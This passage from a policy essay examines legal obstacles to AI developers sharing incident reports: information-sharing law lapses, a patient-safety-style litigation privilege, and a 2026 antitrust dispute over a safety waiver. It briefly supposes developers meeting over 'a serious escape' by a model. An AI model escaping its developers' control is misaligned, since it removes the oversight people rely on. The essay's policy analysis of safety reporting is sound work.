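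Another lapse might not stop companies from sharing. Daniel saw little change in existing exchanges after the Act first expired, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That risk matters more for AI than for banking, because most AI exchanges are new or don't exist yet. Industry groups wrote in a letter, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), that the administration has said Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections.

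A consortium can prepare for a lapse by adding terms on confidentiality and permitted uses to its contract. Mondaq suggests contract terms as a possible substitute for the Act's protections, but a contract binds only the firms that sign it. A promise among members not to use one another's reports in court would not bind a customer or a state attorney general.

### Keeping reports out of court

SAFE's draft offers no formal safe harbour to a company that discloses a damaging incident. Its supporters expect companies to share incident data as they already share threat intelligence, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but threat intelligence mostly describes attackers, whereas SAFE would ask developers for incident reports that lawyers for the people harmed could use against them.

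A court can order a company to produce a report even if the report is marked confidential. Involving the company's lawyers may not help either. A lawyer's advice to a client is normally privileged, which means an opponent can't demand to see it, but a company usually loses that privilege if it shows the advice to a competitor. The 2015 Act preserves privilege when a company sends indicators to the federal government, but not when it sends reports to rivals.

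The Department of Homeland Security's ANCHOR-CI councils address a different problem, which is how companies and officials can talk privately about threats to critical infrastructure. They are intended to succeed a council that the department dissolved in March 2025. The older council was exempt from the federal law that generally requires advisory committees to meet in public. Such an exemption helps a developer brief officials frankly, but it would not by itself excuse an illegal exchange between competitors or keep a developer's records out of a lawsuit.

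#### The privilege for patient safety work

American hospitals come much closer to having the legal protection that SAFE lacks. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send analyses of errors and near misses to a *patient safety organisation*, a body that the federal government lists for the purpose. The organisation compares reports from many hospitals and advises them on preventing similar errors. With narrow exceptions, courts and regulators can't demand these reports or use them as evidence. Anyone who improperly discloses a report that identifies a patient, a hospital or the person who reported the error may have to pay a penalty.

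The law protects the analysis but not the underlying facts. A patient injured by a surgeon can still get the medical record and question the staff. If an AI developer had the same protection, a victim could still get its logs and the messages its engineers sent during the incident, but not the later report explaining the cause to other developers. Without that report, the victim would need more time and expert help to reconstruct what had happened.

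Drawing this line has caused years of litigation. Hospitals have claimed the privilege for records that state law already required them to keep or report, and the Supreme Courts of Kentucky and Florida both rejected such claims. A law for AI should make clear from the start that a report California requires from a developer does not become secret because the developer also sends a copy to a consortium.

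Pilots who report to NASA get protection from a penalty, while hospitals get a legal privilege that limits the use of a document in lawsuits. The hospital privilege is the better model for developers that mainly fear lawsuits, because an aviation regulator can waive its own fines but not a victim's claim. In the payoff model, if a privilege lowered the cost of each report from 6 to 4, the consortium would have to catch only about 17% of withheld reports instead of 37.5%. A privilege would not help much with reports that members withhold for fear of losing customers.

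The main argument against a privilege is that it also shelters careless companies. A developer might label every embarrassing document a safety analysis, and the public might learn less about AI incidents than it does now from lawsuits. Congress could limit these risks by protecting only prompt, honest reports and requiring the body that receives them to publish the general lessons.

### The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver

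On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the advance of the most capable models while safety research caught up. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that the work need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

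Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the other leaders' same-day public replies to Amodei and a July statement in which senior employees described the pressure not to slow down alone. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

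An agreement may be hard to prove when so much of the evidence consists of public statements. The complaint, as reported, also does not challenge the exchange of incident reports, but it shows how such an exchange could lead to a similar claim. If six developers meet to discuss a serious escape and then all postpone their next models, subscribers could allege that the developers agreed to the delays at that meeting.

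#### Officials and experts

Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

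Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any leading laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a predecessor, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both but cautions that the 2014 statement may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

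The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the issue to its panel of antitrust experts, which it says includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations. In answers that the Chamber published in November as *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Many of these experts advise companies, so hostility towards business is unlikely to explain their answer.

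#### The arguments for and against an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of a lawsuit can prevent useful cooperation even if the companies would win. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes this case and counts sharing incidents and near misses among the kinds of cooperation the law should encourage. The September lawsuit strengthens the argument because private plaintiffs brought it, and only Congress can block private suits. Agency guidance would reassure companies only about action by the agencies themselves. Congress granted such an exemption in the 2015 Act, without any obvious increase in price-fixing among security firms.

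Opponents of an exemption reply that companies are already cooperating. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. By then, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange had been running for more than a year. An exemption might therefore add little to safety while making it easier for the largest developers to agree on a slower pace or keep others out. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has the same worry about rules written "behind an antitrust waiver".

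The breadth of the exemption matters a great deal. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The objections to that proposal are serious because an agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, however good the reason. Incident reports don't limit what customers can buy, and with the commercial details removed, they resemble the technical data that the agencies accepted in 2014.

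There is a modest case for new antitrust protection for incident reports alone. In April the companies had doubts even about sharing data on distillation. A business review letter might remove most of that doubt without new legislation. If Congress preferred a statute, it could extend the 2015 Act's exemption to technical reports of a model's misbehaviour, but not to release dates, prices or boycotts. It could also limit the exemption to bodies that publish their admission criteria and give members a hearing before expelling them.
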